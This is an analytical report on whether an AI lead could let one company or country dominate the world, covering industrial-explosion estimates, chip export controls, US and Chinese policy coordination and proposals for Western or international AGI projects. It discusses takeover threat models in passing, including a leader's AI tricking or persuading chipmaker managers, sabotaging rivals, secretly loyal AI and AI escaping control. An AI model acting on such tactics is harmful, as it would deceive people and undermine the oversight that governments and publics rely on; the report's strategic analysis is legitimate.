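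Davidson also expects competition among AI companies to let factory owners keep more of the gains. One commenter doubted this, arguing that superintelligent AI systems at rival companies would be clever enough to agree among themselves to keep most of the gains, unless regulation stopped them. That would be coordination between the companies, even if no executive had proposed it.

### One company against the rest of the world

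In an appendix to his essay, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. He thinks a company would be better coordinated than a country and more willing to turn down trades that help others catch up.

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might be the first to automate AI research and pull ahead by rapidly improving its algorithms. It could then buy most of the world's AI chips, because impressive demonstrations would attract investors and its algorithms would get more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. To keep the monopoly for months or years, it would fight antitrust cases and try to make the government too dependent on its services to break it up.

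Such a company would control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, since AI would by then do far more of it than people. But it would also need more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and infrastructure). Davidson estimates that everyone else's capital is worth about $400 trillion, four times the world's annual output. Nobody could buy that much, even at $1 trillion a year. The company would have to start with a small amount of capital and use it to build more, quickly enough to overtake everyone else before a competitor developed comparable AI.

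In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If its capital doubled every month, it would end with 2⁹ times as much, or $512 trillion, which is more than the $400 trillion it needs. But Davidson estimated that physical capital would double only about once a year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human intellectual work). Reaching $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings, so at that rate the company would need more than eight years.

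A commenter asked Davidson why he had used the doubling time when AGI arrives, rather than later, when AI would be better. Davidson explained that once the rest of the world had AGI too, its larger stock of capital would let it build more machines than the company, learn more from building them, and so improve faster. He then realised that this assumed smarter AI couldn't learn more from each machine.

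He now thinks the clock should start when the software intelligence explosion stalls. After that, competitors can develop roughly equal AI, so the company has to get ahead in physical capital before they catch up. It would start with much better AI than in his original example and would have had longer to experiment with robots. It could also learn from several successive generations of machines, while the rest of the world built the same amount in a single generation.

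He suggested that the most plausible version has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and gets shorter. The table shows how much the outcome depends on this shortening. Its last row uses a rate the commenter proposed, at which the doubling time halves every three doublings.

| Starting capital | Time available | Doubling time | Result |
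|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 year | $1.7 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 month | $512 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 1 month | $16 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 1 month at first, then steadily shorter | Passes $400 trillion after about 4 months |

In Davidson's revised case, the company ends up with only 4% as much capital as everyone else if the doubling time is fixed at a month, but it wins with two months to spare under the shorter doublings. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, but he found its success more plausible than before.

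The company also needs its own government not to intervene. Davidson notes that the government would have strong reasons to intervene, because factories can make weapons. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a private company less likely than a government or a group of governments to turn an AI lead into world government, because the state has far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. A company may already have the internal coordination that a country lacks, but it depends more than a country does on others not acting to stop it.

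### How fast robots and factories could multiply

The result of that calculation depends on the doubling time. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. In their review of economic models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) found that growth would rise dramatically if machines could produce more machines without human labour. Automating research alone might not have that effect.

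Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs, replaces its workers with robots and computer chips, and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. He then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output would double roughly every year. If people consumed half of that output, doubling would take 20 months.

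These figures describe an economy already organised for growth, with far more machinery and metal production than today's. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from the series that gives the detailed calculations, estimates how long the American economy would take to reach that state. Machinery and metals could double within months, but energy production, which everything else needs, would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. Running all equipment around the clock would cut the first doubling of energy production to 2.4 years, but construction time would bring it back to about four.

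More investment would shorten this process only modestly. In a simplified version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into the automated sector, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1%. Seizing existing property also helps little, because most of it is housing, shops and other things that can't be used to build factories. Even if the economy could recycle all of its unneeded buildings and equipment without loss, energy production would double only a few months sooner.

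That last finding also suggests that Davidson's $400 trillion target is too high, since the company wouldn't need to match the world's houses and shops. Davidson and Kokotajlo agreed in their exchange that capital should be weighted by its usefulness to the new economy. If only a tenth of the $400 trillion were useful, the company would need about 5.3 doublings from $1 trillion instead of 8.6. At one doubling a year, that would still take far longer than a nine-month lead.

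Robot production is starting from a very low base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but they consider this trend unreliable because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The established robotic arm industry makes about 570,000 arms a year, and its output was doubling only every eight years.

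Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, though Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Humanoids also need precision gearboxes at their joints, and the world currently makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. In the wartime precedents they cite, annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold before the Second World War mobilisation to 2.8-fold afterwards, but building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took four years.

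At ordinary construction speeds, Davidson's company could use up its nine months before its first new factory opened. But these estimates assume human engineers and managers, and leave out robots that help build robots. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo predicted that superintelligent AI would create a robot economy within months, for example by converting car factories.

The prospect of profit would give investors good reason to build robots quickly. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks if it worked around the clock. But its owner can't buy a second robot with those earnings unless a factory has the capacity to make one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that the speed of construction would limit growth at first. It still considers a doubling time of months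 possible, and cites fruit flies as an example of how quickly small machines might copy themselves, though this comparison leaves out constraints such as planning permission.

Much faster growth would probably need new technology. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build "nanobots", microscopic machines that assemble things, in under three months at between 5% and 50%. The AI would do most of the work through theory, then run many experiments in parallel in laboratories around the world. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. Neither had any data on such machines, so a monthly doubling remains a guess about what far better AI could invent. The estimates of a year or more are based on existing industries.

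If the slower estimates are right, followers have time to develop similar AI before the leader dominates production, so existing industry matters more. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. China's ability to build factories much faster than Western countries would help it do this.

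Binder doesn't think anybody needs to organise the industrial explosion. Investors would pay for it, and a place that banned the robots would lose the business to places that allowed them. But the same competition would spread robot factories across many countries. He says that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rivals' production. That is true if both sides start at the same size. A leader that started with a quarter of its rivals' industry would only catch up with them in those two years.

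### Bargaining with ASML and TSMC

National totals can also hide a shortage of a single kind of machine. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that advanced chips might limit growth regardless of spending, because they take so long to make and the industry is so complex. The reply was that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, although nobody had yet examined that part in detail. Another reader suggested that it might be easy to make many more older chips but hard to make more of the machines that print the most advanced ones.

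ASML makes those machines, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to produce chips for other companies. Davidson argues that an AI leader would grow much faster with the knowledge, equipment and skilled staff of firms like these. The firms could demand a large share of the profits in return, perhaps large enough to keep the leader from outgrowing the rest of the world.

If ASML waits six months for the runner-up in AI, it gives up only six months of income from a deal with the leader. The leader has more to lose, because its whole lead may be gone by then. If the leader tries to replace ASML instead, the runner-up can partner with ASML and close some of the gap.

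Kokotajlo thought the leader had several ways around this. It could hack into ASML and steal its data, or buy the company in a hostile takeover. It could offer ASML's suppliers enormous sums and build its own machines in less than six months. Its AI could also trick or persuade ASML's managers, lobby governments, or bribe employees and even board members. He added that ASML is about the closest thing to a monopoly the leader would face. Robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing come from many firms, which would find it hard to coordinate a refusal.

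Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases for the leader, but said many other parts of the chip industry have monopolies about as strong as TSMC's. He didn't expect hacking to work, since these companies keep sensitive data on offline machines. Going to ASML's suppliers would take many months, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of the suppliers' output. He accepted that highly persuasive AI or military pressure would let the leader keep more of the gains.

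*AGI and World Government* suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold essential chipmaking components unless the leader shared its AI. A leading project run by several governments would be less vulnerable to this threat, because it could include the whole supply chain. The followers' leverage here depends on their coordination, and the leader can weaken that leverage by bringing some of them into its own coalition.

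Davidson listed the points on which he thought the disagreement turned:

- How far AI improves during the software intelligence explosion.
- How fast industry is growing as that explosion ends, which also depends on how hard it is to build robots that multiply quickly.
- How long the leader is the only one with superintelligent AI. This depends on the gap to the next developer and on whether the leader dares to sabotage it.
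- Whether the leader can take nearly all the gains from trade with firms such as ASML. That would be easier if its AI were very persuasive or could rediscover their methods with far fewer experiments.

The extent of the software explosion affects all the other factors. If AI is only somewhat better than the best human engineers, ASML can keep its secrets and wait for a runner-up to catch up. If AI becomes good enough to reinvent ASML's machines in weeks, a six-month lead might be enough without the company's help. The length of the monopoly differs from the other factors because the leader can deliberately extend it. If the leader used sabotage to keep everyone else from superintelligence for years, ASML would have no runner-up to wait for.

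### A small country with a six-month lead

Kokotajlo used Israel to show how little industry a leader might need at the start. He first imagined Israel six months ahead with 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped this version at once because he thought the United States would catch up quickly with so many more chips. He then simply assumed that Israel had superintelligence and the United States was six months away from it, a setup he called unlikely.

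In this story, Israel earns practically unlimited income from drugs, video games, films, software and consulting. It spends the money on rare minerals and other materials and converts its factories to make cheap, effective robots. By the time the United States is converting factories for its first robots, Israel is producing advanced robots and weapons in large numbers and is months away from filling its desert with fusion reactors and strip mines. Kokotajlo conceded that Israel would eventually have to take territory or expand into space, since the rest of the world would otherwise catch up.

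Davidson asked whether this assumed a merger of the AI company and the government, followed by a nationwide effort to use Israel's workers and machines. Kokotajlo thought the company might succeed without either, by selling popular products and using the money to build a self-sustaining robot economy, after which the money would be almost worthless.

The people who sold it minerals and labour would therefore have helped to build an economy that no longer needed them. Each seller still has a good reason to sell, because refusing a high price achieves nothing if somebody else accepts it. Only a joint refusal could work, and Kokotajlo excluded a very strong embargo when he first made his claim. He also wasn't sure an embargo would succeed, since that would depend on how much industry and raw material the robot economy needed to get started. This question matters more for Israel than for the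 United States or China, because Israel is small and has far fewer factories and minerals of its own.

### Claiming the resources of space

Davidson's other route to dominance is to take resources that nobody owns yet. The largest is sunlight in space, which might let a country produce a billion times as much if it didn't run out of materials.

He thinks a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources. If it claims 90% of the solar system's resources while better technology gives it 90% of world output, it would keep most of its advantage even after other countries catch up.

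It is less clear that space would create dominance in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, which would make everyone much richer but leave the split at 60 to 40. To turn 60% into 99%, the leader would need some way to take almost all of the new resources, and other countries would have strong reasons to stop it if they expected this. Davidson suggests that they might not try if the leader could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

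A big enough head start in space might also give the leader control of physical production. If equipment there doubled every month, a leader that arrived six months early would have 64 times as much as it started with when the first follower arrived. If it doubled once a year, the leader would have only about 1.4 times as much. If the leader started with little, even 64 times that amount might leave nearly all of the solar system unclaimed, so the follower could still build its own share unless the leader kept it out. *AGI and World Government* lists blocking others from space among the things a superintelligent project might do. The leader would have to decide to do that, and it would lose what Davidson saw as the main attraction of outgrowing the world, which was that a country could do it without acting aggressively.

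Kokotajlo thought money earned on Earth wouldn't protect the followers. Germany might collect large taxes from robot factories on its soil, but it would need spacecraft to claim anything beyond Earth, and the leader could refuse to sell it any. Countries that wanted a share would do better to get an agreement early, while the leader still needed their minerals, machines and workers.

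## Whether the United States or China acts as a single player

An early agreement of this kind would bind governments, and each government would have to make its own ministries and companies comply. People who use phrases such as "the US wins the AI race" assume that governments can do this. They also don't specify which American actor would win, and a president, a cabinet department and a chip company may want different things.

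### The unitary-actor assumption

Scholars of international relations often treat a state as a unitary actor that has one set of aims and chooses the option that serves them best. This lets them study a rivalry as a game with a few players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI this way, with the United States and China as the players. Adding dangers such as misuse and proliferation to the model can give the two sides reason to cooperate.

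The political scientist Graham Allison challenged the assumption that a state acts as a single player in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis in three ways. First, he treated each government as a single rational planner. Then he treated it as a collection of large organisations that follow their own routines. Soviet crews, for example, laid out the missile sites in Cuba as they did at home and failed to camouflage them, which made the secret deployment easier to spot from the air. Finally, he treated policy as the result of bargaining among officials who run different departments and see different problems, so the government may do something that none of them wanted.

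Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that presidents appoint these officials and can overrule them. If a department ignores the president, perhaps he didn't care enough to insist.

A country can be ahead in AI without acting as a single player, since American models and chips count towards the American lead whoever owns them. But Davidson's route to dominance also requires the country to withhold its technology, and to do that it must act much more like a single player.

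### Four years of chip controls

Export controls on AI chips are the main American attempt to keep a rival from catching up. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The bureau cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

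A year later the bureau closed some gaps. It added a limit on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size, because Chinese buyers could have got around the limit on each chip's power by combining many smaller chips. The new rules also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and told officials to refuse licences for China by default, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, adopted their own controls in 2023.

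In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration came closer than any other American government has to managing the spread of AI as a whole. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a rule that would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners. The rule set a cap for many other countries and presumed refusal for the most sensitive ones. It also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it.

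In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed the policy, saying Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for this for months, arguing that shutting American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Officials seem to have accepted a version of that argument. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they hoped sales of an older chip would slow China's effort to build its own, and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

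The terms, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2026, included:

- a limit on shipments to China and Macau of 50% of what the seller ships to American customers for use at home;
- testing by a third party in the United States;
- a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country on their way to China.

A unitary actor might have chosen this policy, because keeping a rival dependent on slightly outdated chips could preserve a lead better than a ban that drives it to make its own. The policy also fits Allison's account of bargaining, because Nvidia got sales, the Treasury got revenue, and the officials who worried about China kept the ban on the best chips. We can't tell from the decision alone which explanation is right.

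Sales were much smaller than the permission allowed. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. That was about 2% of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia didn't disclose how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200.

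Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, and that about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the Hong Kong stock would add about 30% to the roughly two million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason.

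### Orders that the Commerce Department didn't carry out

A dispute over Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is better evidence of how Washington makes these decisions. Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, and American officials suspect it of diverting some to China. The company has said there is no evidence of this. The Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export blacklist. "Commerce has the pen," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 13, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

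According to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, Trump approved curbs three times, in May, in August and on November 5, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled. Their account, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*, relies on unnamed officials. At the November meeting, Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who sided with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump then told everyone to get it done. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick proposed to draw up options and come back with them. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

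If that account is right, Krasner's objection doesn't fully explain what happened, because the president did overrule his official and the department still didn't act. But Trump may not have wanted to insist. He was about to meet Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that when reporters asked about the split in his administration, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". Lutnick had warned that tighter limits could start a trade war, which was a reasonable fear because China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

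The other departments then bypassed Commerce. On November 16, Commerce's export bureau issued the rule on foreign data centres. Its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign of the split between agencies.

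The rule addresses a longstanding gap. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes a separate licensing requirement for chips sent to those four countries or Brazil.

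The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to tell companies that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and had asked Congress for a new law to control such rentals.

Chinese officials can use these divisions. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* said Beijing recognises that quarrels inside the administration are driving the latest curbs, so it has reason to stay on good terms with Trump and negotiate with the officials friendliest to it. Trump has suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist.

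Still, two administrations from opposing parties have kept the most advanced chips off the Chinese market for four years. Nvidia sought permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, and Trump never gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. So the United States can agree on a simple ban and keep to it, but it has been much less consistent about older chips, rentals and smuggling.

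### What the controls achieved

The controls coincide with a very large gap in computing power between the United States and China and a gap of only months between their best models. Nobody knows how large either gap would have been without controls, because American companies also had more money to spend.

The restrictions seem to have hurt Chinese companies, but some appear to have got around them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that Chinese companies had come to rely on rented chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China. American officials had already accused DeepSeek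 and Moonshot of training on Blackwell chips. The patterns don't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

Anthropic has urged the United States and its allies to stop chip smuggling and distillation, and thinks that doing so might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. Anthropic would benefit from such a lead, and its forecast depends on enforcement that the US government hasn't managed so far. The forecast still supports Davidson's side of the argument, because even a company near the front believes its country will keep a long lead only if somebody organises the effort.

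American companies disagree about export controls. Anthropic wants tighter controls, Nvidia spent years fighting them, and each can present its own interest as the national interest.

### The government and its developers

In one of several public disputes between the US government and American AI developers in 2026, Anthropic wanted limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. It describes the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies. The dispute shows that the government could hurt a leading developer even while relying on its model.

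In September, several AI developers' chief executives endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development, but Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. This reverses the roles in a simple model of a race, where the government restrains companies that want to go faster.

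Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord on September 29. The next day, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the investigation had already been under way for weeks, so one part of the government was investigating companies while another negotiated with them.

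On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. An office like this could get the departments to act together, but the Megaspeed case suggests it can do so only if its head can make the others carry out a decision.

None of this rules out unity in an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that the research organisation RAND ran to test how officials might react. In each of six runs, participants learned that the Chinese Communist Party had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted government support on that basis.

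Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. A crisis might therefore unite the government only if its members already agree on what AGI would do.

### Direction and competition in China

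China may look more like a single player from abroad. Over the past decade, its government has developed a plan for "military-civil fusion" to speed the flow of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. China also came close to acting as a coordinated actor must when companies that needed computing power held off buying H200 chips because the government told them to. Officials wanted them to use Chinese processors and worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. According to Tom's Hardware, officials had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered tying imports to purchases of domestic chips.

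The companies obeyed only up to a point and did not give up foreign computing power for the sake of national self-reliance. Several still got thousands of H200s, others rented restricted chips abroad, and some may have trained models on Blackwell chips. The government might have tolerated this because it gained capable models while its official policy still favoured Chinese chips.

China's government also doesn't seem to be organising a single push for AGI. The Wire China reports no sign of major investment in an equivalent of the Manhattan Project. The state has concentrated on spreading the use of AI through its AI+ Initiative, and in April 2025 it passed a law promising private companies stronger protection. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't as central there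 as it is in Silicon Valley. It calls China's approach a messy mix that is still developing.

Some contributors to the Chinese debate favour more coordination. A commentary published by China-US Focus argues that the market alone can't handle AGI and that research on it needs long-term investment across many sectors. Even so, it would have the state set up institutions rather than choose technologies.

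Competition among provinces also works against a single plan. Local governments want industries of their own, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His complaint shows that central direction hadn't prevented the duplication. Dividing a limited supply of chips among many local projects makes it harder to gather enough for one very large training run.

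Chinese developers compete with one another too, and they don't follow one policy on releasing models. Most of the leading ones publish open weights, but Alibaba has kept its best model closed. Open release has strategic advantages for a country that is behind, because it gives foreign companies a reason to build on Chinese models and lowers the price that American developers can charge. It also reveals little of value to the leader, which already has something better.

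If China took the lead, those incentives would change. Every open release would give its most advanced AI to the United States. If the Chinese government wanted to stay ahead, it would have to tell its companies to stop releasing their models openly, and they would lose the users and developers their free models had attracted. Open weights can also expose a company. The evidence in the study that linked Chinese models to Blackwell chips came from the models' published parameters.

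### One Western project or several

If competing companies can't keep a lead secure, governments might merge them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Davidson, examines how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could achieve some of the same reduction without one and teams inside the project might still compete. The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Combining all the chips could give the West a larger lead, and therefore time to pause when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond by centralising more efficiently, or try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China could also find it politically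 difficult to use its lead to pause.

The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to the government's expertise, but it would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

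Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that centralising would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else. Fewer outside experts could detect misconduct, such as secretly training AI systems to be loyal to one person. The project would also work closely with the government, combining two centres of power that could otherwise check each other. Governments could write rules to limit all this, but rules depend on the project's willingness to obey in a way that competition doesn't, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a very powerful project comply.

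Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though they call the question very uncertain. The answer would change if a single project were the only way to protect models from theft, or if regulators could not restrain racing companies. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe from misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater might accept more concentrated power in return for more time.

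Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who expect AI development to centralise anyway and therefore consider the debate pointless. They argue that rising costs needn't leave only one developer, because two projects could both survive if the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of developing it. Price competition would raise that threshold.

They also argue that the leading project would not necessarily gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government could require the project to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require the project to sell competitors the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

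That last rule would limit the lead as a ratio. If training compute and software efficiency each tripled every year, a tenfold lead would equal about one year of progress. During a software intelligence explosion, it might equal only weeks, so the leader would have to hand over models soon after building them. The rule would matter most then, but the leader would also have the strongest reason to evade it. The rule would also work only if a government wanted to enforce it.

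### An international project

An alternative is a project that several governments own. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models this on Intelsat, an organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would ban training runs above a certain size outside the project, which would give it a monopoly on AGI.

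The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15% of the votes, which would bring the American share to 67%, just over two thirds. Each founder could also shut down the project's data centres, and no country would hold a complete copy of the models' parameters.

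The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also pressure it by refusing to sell it chipmaking machines, selling them to China instead or starting a rival project, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought concedes in its proposal that such threats seem unlikely today, but argues that they would become more plausible if governments thought superintelligence was near.

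This would be concentration by agreement, since the members would create a monopoly together and try to stop any one of them from controlling it. It has the same problem as a single Western project. If the AI became powerful enough, the country hosting half of the data centres might ignore a vote it lost, and the other members would have to use their shutdown switches in time. The proposal's author has grown more doubtful that an international project is a good idea, partly because a software explosion now seems likely to be milder and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to solve alignment.

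### How far centralisation decides the outcome

Pavel, Ke and colleagues wrote eight scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), after reviewing earlier work and interviewing AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose scenarios for the size of their consequences rather than their likelihood.

| Outcome | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
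|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues consider the degree of centralisation a crucial determinant of the outcome. Their table can't establish that, since they deliberately filled in every combination. Their scenarios are more useful for showing how each outcome might come about. In the one where a coalition of democracies leads, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, and nobody begins with a decisive lead. The United States gains one by adopting AGI quickly and coordinating with its allies to deny chips and data to adversaries.

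Pavel and colleagues point out that export controls may themselves centralise development by leaving fewer countries with enough chips to compete. Cheaper training would have the opposite effect and make such controls less useful.

The Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations sorts its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Speed matters to the dispute between Davidson and Kokotajlo because faster progress gives governments less time to settle internal disagreements. This makes it harder for the leading country to organise export bans and for the countries behind it to organise a response.

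CNAS takes issue with the idea that building AGI first settles the matter. Its report argues that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. It considers five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over the information people see around the world;
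- new military capabilities;
- AI that escapes control or pursues the wrong goals on a large scale;
- political effects further downstream, such as damage to social cohesion.

Several of these could weaken the country that leads. If its economy grew quickly while millions of its citizens lost their jobs, its government might be less able to act on a single plan than before. The report also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which assumes that a leader's secrets would still leak.

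*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that doesn't depend on staying ahead. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, regardless of who reaches AGI first. This requires less American unity than a long campaign of denial, because exporters wouldn't have to keep turning down foreign customers.

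### The countries in between

Middle powers, which have substantial resources but no frontier developer to match the American or Chinese leaders, can make either country's plan succeed or fail. ASML's chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, and many of the data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies were in Southeast Asia. The United States can apply its rules in these countries only if local companies and officials cooperate, or if it can punish them for refusing.

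Southeast Asian countries have so far tried to do business with both sides, but that is becoming harder. The November rule lets Washington impose import restrictions and other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said that month that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Disclosure helps the United States enforce its rules without requiring Malaysia itself to turn away Chinese customers.

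Closer allies have more to gain from joining the leader. The 2025 diffusion rule would have given 18 of them access to chips without individual licences, but the US government dropped it within months, after a change of president. That reversal gives allies one reason to want a treaty with votes and shutdown switches rather than an exemption that the United States can withdraw.

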